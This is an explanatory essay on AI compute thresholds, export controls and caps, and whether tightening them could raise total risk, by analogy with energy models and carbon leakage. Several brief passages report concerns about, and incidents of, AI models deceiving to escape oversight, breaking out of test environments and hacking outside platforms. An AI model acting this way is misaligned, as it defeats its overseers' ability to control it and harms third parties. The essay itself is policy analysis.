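# Can a tighter limit on AI computing power raise the risk it is meant to lower?

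## How governments limit AI computing power, and why

Compute, short for computing power, is the arithmetic that computers perform to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. In the past few years, governments have begun to control AI partly by regulating compute. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. The United States requires a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Some researchers would go further and forbid training above a compute ceiling. The reasoning is much the same in each case: more compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more damage, and computing hardware is easier to find and count than ideas.

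Such limits could also do harm. A 2018 study of energy models found that a higher carbon price can raise emissions, because clean but expensive fuels may no longer fit within a fixed budget. A limit on compute might have a similar effect if developers switched to riskier chips or methods that the rule doesn't cover. Judging whether this happens first requires knowing what counts toward the limits.

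### What training compute is and how to count it

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts the parameters by running large amounts of data through the model and correcting its errors. Inference is the use of the finished model. Both consist of arithmetic on chips, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps such as an addition. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model gives so many answers that its total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The main thresholds nevertheless apply only to training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared European, American and British schemes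 and found that none attaches a duty to inference.

Thresholds on training are set in FLOP, which measures an amount of work, while limits on chip exports restrict speed, which chip makers advertise in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the figures for Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip. It performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that pace, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the point at which the EU's strictest duties for AI models begin. Developers get there in months because they run thousands of chips at once.

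For a standard language model there is a short formula, which the European Commission (2025) recommends in its guidelines for developers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations training performs per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct it afterwards takes about four more operations. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the 10^25 threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

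Training compute therefore depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. Another model in the Commission's list has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so it used more compute, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

A developer can also calculate the total from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission does this for an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. If each chip has a top speed of 300 trillion operations per second and achieves half that speed, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. Laws differ on which activities count toward the total, and developers can respond to those differences, but the basic quantity is simple enough for a company's accountants to check.

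### Why regulators use compute as a stand-in for risk

Regulators worry about misuse, such as someone using a model to break into computers or make a biological weapon. They also worry about loss of control, where a model acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it, and about a rival state gaining a military advantage. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, the first legal instrument with a compute threshold, listed weapons, cyberattacks and models that might escape human oversight through deception among its concerns. Loss of control was largely hypothetical then, but by November 2026 *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California, could cite dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

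Nobody can test a model for these dangers before it exists, but regulators can measure compute in the meantime, and compute is loosely related to what the model will be able to do. Researchers have found regular mathematical relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's error rate in predicting data. Error falls fairly smoothly as compute increases, but useful or dangerous abilities develop less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when the scores jumped. The link between ability and actual harm is looser still, since harm also depends on who gets the model and what they do with it.

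Governments use compute instead of better measures of danger mostly for practical reasons. A developer has to budget for a training run and so can estimate its FLOP in advance, which means duties can begin before the model is finished. Test results are available only after training, and user numbers only after release. A cloud company that rents out the chips can verify the figure without learning the developer's secrets. And because large training runs are expensive, a high enough threshold exempts university groups and small companies.

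How high to set a compute threshold is disputed. A fixed threshold that covers only a handful of companies at first will not keep doing so as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest runs grow a hundredfold in a little over three years, and they are now roughly a hundred times above the EU's threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He argues that leading models now take roughly 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold would also catch smaller developers and could give the richest laboratories an edge.

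Another argument for limiting compute is that chips are physical objects, so a government may be able to stop a shipment of them at a border even when it cannot stop ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts compute with data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and can be used by one person without leaving less for others. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. A small number of firms also dominate several steps in chip manufacturing.

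Heim and Koessler argue that developers will find compute rules hard to get around, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker and therefore less risky model. This claim matters most here because, if it always held, a tighter limit could hardly make things worse. But they make it for a *given* architecture and training algorithm, and developers are free to change both. Heim and Koessler regard better algorithms as gradual progress, not active circumvention. The progress is still quick, with better algorithms contributing the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months, according to estimates cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds*. Ansari adds that some abilities that would need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the finished model spends longer on each answer.

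Heim and Koessler defend compute as a measure, but only as a first filter that helps regulators choose which models to examine. The examination would then determine the safeguards. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, are more critical but reach nearly the same conclusion, that training compute should not be used alone and works best as an inexpensive initial screen. This is a good argument for requiring companies to report, but a much weaker one for forbidding them to train, because a ban would rest on the FLOP count alone, without a closer look at the model.

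### Reporting thresholds, chip limits and compute caps

A reporting threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer must report, test or manage risks, but may still train. The leading example is the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lower threshold, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* puts at 10^23 FLOP, helps identify which models count as general-purpose. The American order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it on returning to office.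 California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers.

A government can tighten a reporting threshold by lowering it or by adding duties for developers above it. Heim and Koessler see a reason to lower the threshold, because better algorithms put more capability below a fixed line, and a reason to raise it, because cheaper computing brings small developers above the line. California is considering adding duties. Its 2025 law, SB 53, largely leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while the state checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The governor's recommendations of November 2026 would add state safety standards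 and compulsory independent testing, but they are not yet law. Such rules aim chiefly at misuse and loss of control, and a developer can avoid them by getting similar capability from a model that stays under the threshold.

Chip limits cap the performance of chips that a seller may supply to certain buyers without a licence, mainly to deny a rival military advantage. The United States has restricted sales to China this way since October 2022. The rule, as revised a year later, sets its main threshold at a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This figure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, just above the threshold and therefore controlled. American chip controls remain in force as of December 2026, though Washington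 has repeatedly changed its licensing terms. Tightening them means lowering the threshold or applying it to more buyers. A buyer who loses access to one chip will look for another, which may be a weaker model, one made at home or one rented abroad.

A compute cap is an amount of compute that nobody may exceed. No government had enacted one for AI training by December 2026. The closest provision in an American bill is in the SAFE AI Act, which would let a federal agency hold developers to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs", according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Compute is an obvious input to bound, but the quoted provision contains no FLOP figure, and the bill is still a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the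 bill's outline as a response to models that break out of tests and hack other companies. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) does give a figure, but for how a company divides its compute. In its example, a company cuts the share used for research on more capable models from 66% to 20% and may use the rest for other work, such as serving customers.

Supporters of caps mostly fear losing control of AI, and want to slow development until safety methods catch up. Tightening a cap means lowering the amount of computing power it allows. A cap puts more pressure on developers than a reporting threshold does. A company above a reporting threshold can comply and carry on, so it will not spend more on avoiding the rule than compliance would cost. A cap does not give it that option. The company must either give up the extra capability or get it another way, by using methods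 that need less training compute or by training in a country without the cap.

### When a rule fails and when it backfires

Evidence that people get around a rule does not prove that the rule is harmful, though it is often offered as proof. Suppose a developer trains a model above a reporting threshold, notifies the government and runs the required safety tests. The government then doubles the number of tests. If the developer ignores the new tests and otherwise carries on as before, the tightening has failed; it has taken some effort and left the danger unchanged. But if the developer finds a way to reach the same capability with a training run below the threshold, neither the new tests nor the old ones apply and the government no longer knows that the model exists, so the danger is greater than it was under the looser rule.

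A single case like this does not mean the whole rule has backfired. Other developers may have stayed above the line and run the extra tests, and their models may be safer for it. The rule backfires if the total risk from everyone who develops or uses AI, whether or not the rule covers them, ends up higher than it would have been had the government never tightened the limit. Risk may well be higher than the year before simply because AI has improved, so that comparison does not show whether the rule backfired.

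A limit on AI computing power could raise risk even if every company complied with it, so compliance figures don't settle whether it reduces risk. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive over the alleged diversion of its chips to China. If the allegations are true, that was evasion, which investigators can find and prosecutors can punish. A developer who trains below the limit, however, has broken no law.

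## How a higher carbon price raises emissions in an energy model

In a model, a carbon price can also do harm even when everyone obeys it. *Counter-intuitive behaviour of energy system models under CO2 caps and prices* (Weber, Heinrichs and colleagues, 2018; published in *Energy* in 2019) describes a planner who pays the price on every tonne and tries to emit as little as possible, but emits more because the price rose. The researchers found this first in a two-fuel model small enough to solve by hand, and then in two detailed models of Germany.

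A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) emitted, which governments impose through a tax or through permits that polluters must buy. An energy system model is a set of equations for fuels, power plants and demand that a computer solves to find the best plan by a stated measure. Politicians often rely on the results, but energy policy has several conflicting aims. When Weber and colleagues surveyed 1,006 people in Germany in 2014, 51% ranked affordable energy as the country's most important goal, 26% chose reliable supply and 17% chose lower greenhouse gas emissions. The models in the study minimise one quantity at a time, so the modeller has to turn the other aims into limits, and this choice produces odd results such as emissions that rise with the carbon price.

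### Two fuels and two problems

In the small model, a country makes its electricity from lignite and natural gas. Lignite is a soft brown coal, cheap and dirty. Gas costs more and emits less. The country needs a fixed amount of electricity, D, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh), and either fuel could supply all of it. If L and G are the amounts generated from lignite and gas, then

total cost = (cost per MWh of lignite × L) + (cost per MWh of gas × G)

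total emissions = (emissions per MWh of lignite × L) + (emissions per MWh of gas × G)

There are two ways to turn this into a problem with a single answer:

- **Case A:** minimise total cost, subject to total emissions ≤ an emissions cap, and L + G ≥ D.
- **Case B:** minimise total emissions, subject to total cost ≤ a budget, and L + G ≥ D.

Case A is the usual approach. A higher carbon price raises emissions only in case B, which Weber and colleagues call "hypothetical".

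The costs come from a German textbook on the energy industry. Lignite costs €5.40 per MWh of heat, and a lignite plant turns 45% of the heat into electricity, so the fuel for one MWh of electricity costs €12.00. Operating materials add €1.65. Burning the lignite releases 0.41 tonnes of CO2 per MWh of heat, which is 0.911 tonnes per MWh of electricity. Gas costs €36.30 per MWh of heat, and at 56% efficiency the fuel comes to €64.82, plus €3.50 for maintenance and materials. It releases 0.361 tonnes per MWh of electricity. If the carbon price is p euros per tonne, one MWh therefore costs

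lignite: 13.65 + 0.911p

gas: 68.32 + 0.361p

As intended, each extra euro on the carbon price adds about two and a half times as much to the cost of lignite as to the cost of gas. But without a carbon price, lignite is almost €55 cheaper, so it remains the cheaper fuel, even with the charge included, until the carbon price reaches about €99 a tonne.

### Raising the price on a fixed budget

Suppose, for illustration, that the planner in case B has a budget of €59.2 per MWh of demand. This follows the paper's rule, which sets the budget at the cost of the cheapest possible supply under the highest carbon price considered. If that price is €50, the cheapest supply is all lignite, which costs 13.65 + 0.911 × 50 = €59.2 per MWh.

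The planner wants as much gas as the money will buy. Starting from all lignite, each MWh switched to gas costs the difference between the two fuels, so

gas share = (budget − cost of lignite) ÷ (cost of gas − cost of lignite)

At a carbon price of €10, lignite costs €22.8 and gas €71.9. The gas share is 36.4 ÷ 49.2, or about 74%, and average emissions are 0.50 tonnes per MWh. This mix uses up the budget, since 74.1% of €71.9 plus 25.9% of €22.8 is €59.2.

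At a carbon price of €40, lignite costs €50.1 and gas €82.8. Now the gas share is 9.1 ÷ 32.7, or about 28%, and average emissions are 0.76 tonnes. The carbon price has quadrupled and emissions have risen by half. The same calculation for the prices in between, and for €50, gives:

| Carbon price (€ per tonne) | Lignite (€ per MWh) | Gas (€ per MWh) | Gas share | Emissions (tonnes per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
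| 10 | 22.8 | 71.9 | 74% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 31.9 | 75.5 | 63% | 0.57 |
| 30 | 41.0 | 79.1 | 48% | 0.65 |
| 40 | 50.1 | 82.8 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 50 | 59.2 | 86.4 | 0% | 0.91 |

When the carbon price rises from €10 to €40 per tonne, the planner's existing mix becomes €15.1 per MWh more expensive, because it emits about half a tonne per MWh. The planner can recover that money only by replacing gas with lignite. Each MWh replaced would have saved €49.2 at the old carbon price but saves only €32.7 at the new one. This narrower gap between the fuels would help gas in an ordinary market, but here it means the planner has to replace more gas to save the same amount. Had the gap stayed at €49.2, gas would have fallen only to about 43% of supply.

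### The comparison with Giffen goods

Weber and colleagues compare this to a Giffen good, which people buy more of, rather than less, when its price rises. It is named after Robert Giffen, whom the economist Alfred Marshall credited with the idea in 1895. Marshall wrote that when bread became more expensive, poor families could no longer afford as much meat, so they bought more bread, which was still the cheapest food.

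In case B, lignite plays the role of bread and gas the role of meat. The fixed demand for electricity is like the calories a family needs, and low emissions are like the pleasure of eating meat. *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption* (Jensen and Miller, 2008) describes poor households in nearly the same terms, as maximising taste once they have met a minimum of calories. The match isn't perfect, because a rise in the price of bread doesn't change the price of meat, while a carbon price makes both fuels more expensive. But the planner would burn more lignite even if only lignite became more expensive.

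Economists explain the puzzle by splitting the effect of a price rise in two. People buy less of the good because the alternatives are now more attractive by comparison. The price rise also leaves them poorer, which makes them buy more of the good if it is something people turn to when they are poor. The first effect is usually much larger. In the two-fuel model, only the second remains, because with two fuels and a fixed total, exactly one mix produces each level of emissions, so the planner can't switch to a cheaper mix with the same emissions.

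For a long time there was no good evidence that real people behave like this. Later work discredited the usual textbook example, potatoes in the Irish famine. In 2006, Jensen and Miller ran an experiment with 1,300 poor urban households in two Chinese provinces. For five months, randomly chosen households received vouchers worth 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30 yuan off each half-kilogram of their staple food. In Hunan the staple was rice, at an average price of 1.2 yuan, so the discounts were substantial. Households there that got less than 80% of their calories from rice ate less of it when it was cheaper. A 1% rise in its price raised their consumption by 0.45%. Those that had been eating a reasonable amount of meat also ate less meat when rice became more expensive, as the theory predicts.

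Households that got more than 80% of their calories from rice did the opposite and ate less of it when its price rose, because they had little other food to cut. The evidence was weaker in the other province, Gansu, where the staple was wheat, and one likely reason is that most families there already ate almost no meat. Giffen behaviour therefore seems to occur only among people who are poor but not too poor. Similarly, a higher carbon price raises the planner's emissions only within a middle range of budgets. A planner with enough money to burn only gas will still do so if the carbon price rises somewhat, and one who already burns only lignite has no gas left to replace. Jensen and Miller also warn against expecting the effect in a whole market, since some buyers may show it while total demand still falls as the price rises.

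### Two detailed models of Germany

The planner has very little choice in a model with two fuels and one equation for demand. A real energy system offers many more ways to save money, so Weber and colleagues repeated the exercise with larger models.

The first, PyPSA, covers the German electricity system in 2015 hour by hour. It includes the power plants, storage, wind and sunshine, and a transmission grid simplified to 128 major substations. Supply has to meet demand at each substation, and no line may carry more than 70% of its rated load. The budget is the lowest cost of running the system at a carbon price of €50 a tonne.

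Raising the carbon price had no effect until it reached €36, which implies that the budget covered the cleanest possible operation up to that price. Above €36, lignite replaced first hard coal, then the less efficient type of gas plant, and finally the efficient type. By the study's inputs, replacing one MWh of hard coal with lignite at a price of €36 saves about €10 and adds only 0.02 tonnes of CO2. Replacing one MWh from an efficient gas plant saves about the same but adds 0.45 tonnes, so the planner replaces efficient gas last. Lignite never replaced wind or solar power, which cost nothing extra to run. Above €50 there was no solution, because even the cheapest way of meeting demand cost more than the budget.

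The second model, IKARUS, covers the whole German energy system, including transport and heating, with thousands of technologies. Weber and colleagues ran it for 2020 under policies already decided, again with a budget based on a carbon price of €50. Actual carbon prices were below €10 when they wrote. They also applied the carbon price to every sector, which the EU's permit system did not.

As the carbon price rose, biomass gave way to gas, oil and eventually coal. Conventional petrol replaced renewable petrol even at moderate carbon prices. In the electricity sector, the planner first gave up combined heat and power plants, which use the heat from generation, then gave up biomass, and then replaced gas with hard coal. IKARUS also shows a loss of efficiency that the two-fuel model can't. Efficient equipment costs more to buy, so a planner who has to spend more on the carbon charge can afford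 less of it. The country then needs more energy to do the same things, which raises emissions on top of the switch to dirtier fuels.

This is good evidence that the effect isn't just a product of having only two fuels. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because the choice of budget guarantees part of the result. At the highest carbon price, the budget covers only the cheapest plan, so the planner has no money left to spend on lowering emissions. At lower prices, there is money to spare. Emissions must therefore be at least as high at the highest price as at any lower one. The models show how the energy mix changes to produce that result and which fuels are used less.

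It also follows that the planner in case B never emits more than one who cares only about cost. The cheapest plan at any carbon price up to €50 fits within the budget, so the planner in case B can always choose it and will choose another only if it is cleaner. In the two-fuel example, a cost-minimising planner would burn only lignite at every price in the table and emit 0.91 tonnes per MWh. The higher carbon price removes the emissions-minimising planner's ability to emit less than that.

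### What happens under an emissions cap

In case A, where the planner minimises cost under an emissions cap, Weber and colleagues find the surprising result that improving a clean technology can reduce its use. They do not show that a tighter cap raises emissions.

Suppose the carbon price is €15 and the efficiency of gas plants rises from 40% to 60% at no extra cost. The emissions cap is 0.505 tonnes per MWh, which is what an all-gas supply emits at 40%, the lowest efficiency. At that efficiency, the planner has to use gas alone. At 60%, gas emits only 0.337 tonnes per MWh, so the planner can add lignite and still meet the cap. It does so because lignite costs €27 per MWh, compared with €69 for gas. Lignite rises from zero to 29% of supply, and gas falls to 71%.

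Emissions are 0.505 tonnes per MWh both before and after the gas plants improve. The cap has held, but the whole improvement was used to lower the bill, when it could have cut emissions by a third. If the government now lowers the cap to 0.40 tonnes, the lignite share drops to 11% and emissions drop to 0.40, as intended.

The effect is more dramatic in PyPSA, where Weber and colleagues capped German power emissions at 112 million tonnes, 40% below what the cheapest operation would emit. They then assumed that every fuel became a little cleaner, as might happen with carbon capture. Once emissions per unit of fuel had fallen by about 9%, lignite and then hard coal had completely replaced the efficient gas plants. Weber and colleagues recommend adjusting the cap as technology improves, which here means tightening it. They note that economists already knew of a similar effect in permit trading,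 where a cleaner technology lowers the price of permits, making it cheaper for others to pollute.

Case A avoids this problem because it caps the harm itself, whereas a compute limit restricts something that only loosely predicts harm. In case B, the government sets a budget and a carbon price but doesn't limit emissions directly.

### What case B needs

**The budget must be strict.** If the planner has enough money to burn only gas, it does so, and a higher carbon price just reduces the money left over. In the example, a budget of €83 per MWh would keep emissions at 0.36 tonnes for any carbon price up to €40.

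Whether emissions rise or fall depends on the assumption that electricity demand is fixed. If people could use less electricity when it became more expensive, the planner wouldn't need to switch fuels. At a carbon price of €40, the mix that was affordable at €10 would cost €74.3 per MWh. Cutting consumption by a fifth would bring the bill back within the budget, and emissions would fall to about 0.40 tonnes per MWh of the original demand.

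**A planner who minimises emissions.** A planner who minimises cost uses clean energy only where it is the cheapest choice, so they have no expensive clean energy to give up when the carbon price rises. In the two-fuel model, this planner burns only lignite until the carbon price reaches €99, then switches to gas. Raising the price either cuts emissions or leaves them unchanged.

For a higher carbon price to raise emissions, the dirty fuel must still be cheaper with the carbon price included. Otherwise, switching to it would save no money. In the two-fuel model, the dirty fuel is cheaper at carbon prices below €99. Fuel prices are different in PyPSA, and with the study's inputs, efficient gas plants become cheaper than lignite at about €58, not far above the €50 at which the exercise stops.

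The result also depends on an assumption in how the model counts costs, which is that the carbon charge comes out of the planner's budget and is not returned. If the government returned the money, the planner could afford 83% gas at every carbon price in the table, and emissions would stay at 0.45 tonnes per MWh. Emissions rise because the charge takes money that the planner would have spent on cleaner fuel.

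These conditions rarely occur together. Weber and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no free energy market has a fixed budget of this kind, but they give examples of politicians and industry groups asking for similar limits. In 2013 Ed Miliband, then leader of Britain's Labour Party, promised to freeze household gas and electricity bills for 20 months. The 2017 Conservative manifesto proposed a cap on energy tariffs. The closest demand to case B came in 2004, when the president of the Austrian industry association called for an overall ceiling on energy costs, including energy taxes and the cost of emissions permits.

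Weber and colleagues conclude that a budget limit is "incompatible" with carbon taxes or permits, but that is too strong a claim about real price caps. A cap on household tariffs limits what a supplier may charge for each unit, but it doesn't oblige the supplier to minimise emissions, and customers can still use less. The cap could reduce spending on clean energy in much the same way as a budget limit, but showing that would take a model of how suppliers respond.

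In models that represent markets, a higher carbon price ordinarily lowers emissions. Ruhnau, Bucksteeg and colleagues (2021), in *Why electricity market models yield different results*, gave the same inputs to five models of the European power sector. The models put 2030 emissions 36–57% below their 2016 level with a carbon price of €27, 45–75% below with a price of €57, and 52–80% below with a price of €87. The ranges are wide mainly because only some of the models allowed for coal plant closures or new investment in renewables.

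Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and Khanna (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, combined 80 studies of 21 actual carbon pricing schemes and found that at least 17 had brought immediate and substantial cuts in emissions. However, this finding is about introducing a carbon price, not about raising one that a planner on a fixed budget already pays, as in case B.

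## When does tightening a limit raise total harm?

The planner in the energy model pays the carbon price whichever fuel it burns, but a compute threshold burdens only one way of building a capable model. Developers therefore have a reason to choose another way even if their budgets are not fixed. Whether total risk rises depends on how much development shifts to the alternative and how much riskier that alternative is.

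### From power plants to AI developers

A developer with a fixed budget might have to match its rivals' capability to stay in business. It can train above the threshold and run the required tests, or it can get similar capability from chips or methods that the rule doesn't cover. If the uncovered route is cheaper but riskier, and the developer uses the safer route as much as its budget allows, the case looks much like the two-fuel model. Capability corresponds to electricity, risk to emissions, governed training to gas and the uncovered route to lignite.

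The comparison fails because a compute threshold is more like a tax on gas alone: the charge falls on only one route. Suppose governed training costs $80 million and reaching the same capability by another route costs $100 million. A $30 million charge on both would leave governed training cheaper, at $110 million against $130 million. If the charge applies only to governed training, the other route is $10 million cheaper, and a developer who cares only about cost will take it.

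The closer parallel in climate policy is therefore carbon leakage, in which a rule that cuts emissions in one place raises them somewhere the rule doesn't apply. For example, a country that taxes emissions from its steelworks may end up importing steel from a country that doesn't.

The budget effect could still occur among developers who do more for safety than the law requires. A developer with $100 million might spend $70 million on keeping up with rivals and $30 million on safety work of its own choosing. If a new rule requires $10 million of tests and paperwork, only $20 million remains for the developer's own safety work. Its models become riskier if the required work reduces risk less than the work it replaced. But the required tests at least buy some safety, whereas the planner gets nothing for the carbon charge.

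The effect also requires the developer's rivals to be outside the rule. If a cap held back every developer, each would need less capability to keep up. The effect also depends on a fixed budget, which a company that can raise more money from investors doesn't have. It is therefore most plausible for a developer that is short of money and competes with companies in countries without the rule.

### The condition for a compute cap

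Suppose a tighter cap reduces the activity it governs by one unit. Some share of that unit, L, reappears outside the rule because of the tightening. This is the leakage rate. Each displaced unit is k times as risky as the same unit would have been under the rule, and k is called the relative risk. If a governed unit carries a risk of r, the cap removes r and the displaced activity adds L × k × r, so

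change in total risk = r × (L × k − 1)

Total risk rises only if L × k, the leakage rate times the relative risk of the substitute, is greater than 1. If 40% of the activity reappears elsewhere, the substitute has to be more than 2.5 times as risky as the original. If it is twice as risky, the cap still removes a fifth of the risk of each unit of activity it displaces. At a leakage rate of 10%, the substitute has to be more than ten times as risky, while at 100% any extra risk is enough.

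Carbon leakage follows the same formula. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, derive it for two countries that supply one market, such as the market for electricity. When one country restricts its own production, carbon leakage equals the share of the lost output that the other country makes up, multiplied by how dirty the other country's production is by comparison. The share depends on how large the foreign supplier is and how easily it can expand:

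share made up = market share ÷ (market share + demand response ÷ supply response)

The two responses are the percentage changes in what customers buy and in what the foreign supplier produces when the price changes by 1%. In one example, the foreign supplier has 20% of the market and raises output by 5% for each 1% rise in price, while customers cut back by only 0.5%. Dividing the customers' response by the supplier's gives 0.1, so the foreign supplier replaces 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, of the lost output. If both countries' plants are equally dirty, carbon leakage is also 67%. If the foreign plants emit twice as much per unit, leakage is 133%, and the restriction raises total emissions. If the foreign supplier raised output by only 1% for each 1% rise in price, it would replace less than 30% of the lost output.

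In this model, the foreign supplier can never replace all of the lost output, because it produces more only if the price rises, and customers buy less overall at a higher price. A tighter limit can therefore backfire only if the substitute is dirtier. The same reasoning should apply to chips, since a manufacturer has to make each one, but it is less safe for training methods. Perino and colleagues assume that each extra unit costs more to produce than the last, but a company that finds a way to train with less compute can reuse it at little cost, and so can anyone who copies it. If a cap prompted such a discovery, the capability gained could exceed the capability lost, and L would be greater than 1.

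For this reason, activity has to be measured by capability, not FLOP. Suppose a developer planned a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but a cap now limits it to 10^25. It switches to a method that gets four times as much out of each FLOP, so its model performs like one trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP by the old method. Measured in FLOP, training has fallen by 90% and nothing has leaked. But the cap removed the equivalent of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer has recovered 3 × 10^25 of it, so the leakage rate is one third.

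The improvement counts as leakage only if the developer adopted the method because of the cap. If it would have adopted the method anyway, its uncapped model would have improved just as much. Even when the cap did cause the change, "equivalent FLOP" is a rough unit, because useful and dangerous abilities don't rise in step with compute.

The condition also changes if companies can comply by becoming cleaner instead of producing less. In the example with dirtier foreign plants, Perino and colleagues replace the limit on production with a carbon price and give the domestic producer considerable room to cut its emissions per unit. Carbon leakage drops from 133% to 60%, because more of the domestic reduction comes from cleaner plants rather than from lost output that other producers would replace. Developers have that choice under a reporting threshold but not under a compute cap.

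### The condition for a reporting threshold

When a government lowers a reporting threshold, it brings more models under the rule. Their developers can comply, or they can switch to a chip or method that keeps them outside. Set the risk of each of these models at 1 before the change. Compliance lowers it by b, because the developer has to test the model and add safeguards. Switching raises it by d. If a share s of developers switch, then

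change in average risk = s × d − (1 − s) × b

Tightening the limit raises total risk only if s × d is greater than (1 − s) × b, where s is the share of developers who switch, d is the fraction by which switching raises a model's risk, and b is the fraction by which compliance lowers it. This means s must exceed b ÷ (b + d). If compliance makes a model 20% safer and switching makes it 10% riskier, total risk rises only if more than two-thirds of developers switch. If switching makes a model 40% riskier, more than a third is enough.

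Tightening a cap raises total harm only if developers turn to a substitute that adds more risk than they remove by giving up capability. A slightly riskier substitute can do net harm under a threshold if enough developers choose it, because the models would have existed anyway.

The size of d depends partly on how much capability a developer loses by switching. A model that keeps 90% of the capability and is 20% riskier per unit of capability has a risk of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so d is 0.08. If it keeps only 80%, its risk is 0.96, and tightening the limit lowers total risk whatever developers do. Heim and Koessler argue that avoiding a threshold generally leads to a weaker and less risky model, which would make d usually negative.

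Adding duties to an existing threshold can be more dangerous than lowering the threshold, because a developer who redesigns its training to avoid the new duties also escapes the old ones. Suppose the old duties have already cut a model's risk from 1 to 0.70, and the new ones would cut it to 0.65. A developer who complies lowers its model's risk by 0.05, and one who avoids the duties raises it by 0.30, so total risk rises if more than one developer in seven avoids them. But few developers would redesign their training to avoid such a small extra duty, unless the old duties had already brought them close to doing so.

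Emissions standards for new cars raise the same problem. A stricter standard makes each new car cleaner, but if it also makes new cars more expensive, some drivers will keep their old ones longer. Here b is the reduction in pollution from the new cars people still buy, and d is the extra pollution from old cars that drivers would otherwise have replaced. An old car may be much dirtier than a new one, so d could be large, but the standard does net harm only if enough drivers put off buying.

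### How much carbon leaks in practice

Economists were estimating carbon leakage long before anyone limited compute. They measure it in tonnes of CO2 rather than in output such as steel or electricity, so their estimates already combine L and k. Leakage above 100% means that the policy raised total emissions.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Leakage is the rise in emissions outside a scheme as a share of the cut inside it. In the 25 modelling studies with comparable figures, it averaged 27% and ranged from −8% to 90%. A negative figure means that emissions also fell outside the scheme, for instance because cleaner technology spread. No estimate passed 100%, the level above which total emissions would rise.

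Estimated leakage was nearly five percentage points lower for each additional 10% of world emissions that a scheme covered. In one set of projections by Paroussos and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, leakage through trade falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's efforts. The level of the carbon price hardly mattered. China's regional trial schemes drove some investment elsewhere even though their carbon price averaged only $5 a tonne. A limit that few countries adopt may therefore leak a good deal even when it is mild.

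Evidence from existing schemes is more mixed. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of international trade and found no statistically significant effect, though most of this research covers years when the EU gave vulnerable industries generous free permits. They did find that companies moved investment to places outside the schemes. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) used trade data for 49 countries and 14 manufacturing sectors and put median leakage at about 3% and the average at 14%. Carbon taxes and permit schemes raised both the volume of imports and the emissions per unit imported, which correspond to L and k. Policies that supported cleaner technology tended to lower the emissions per unit.

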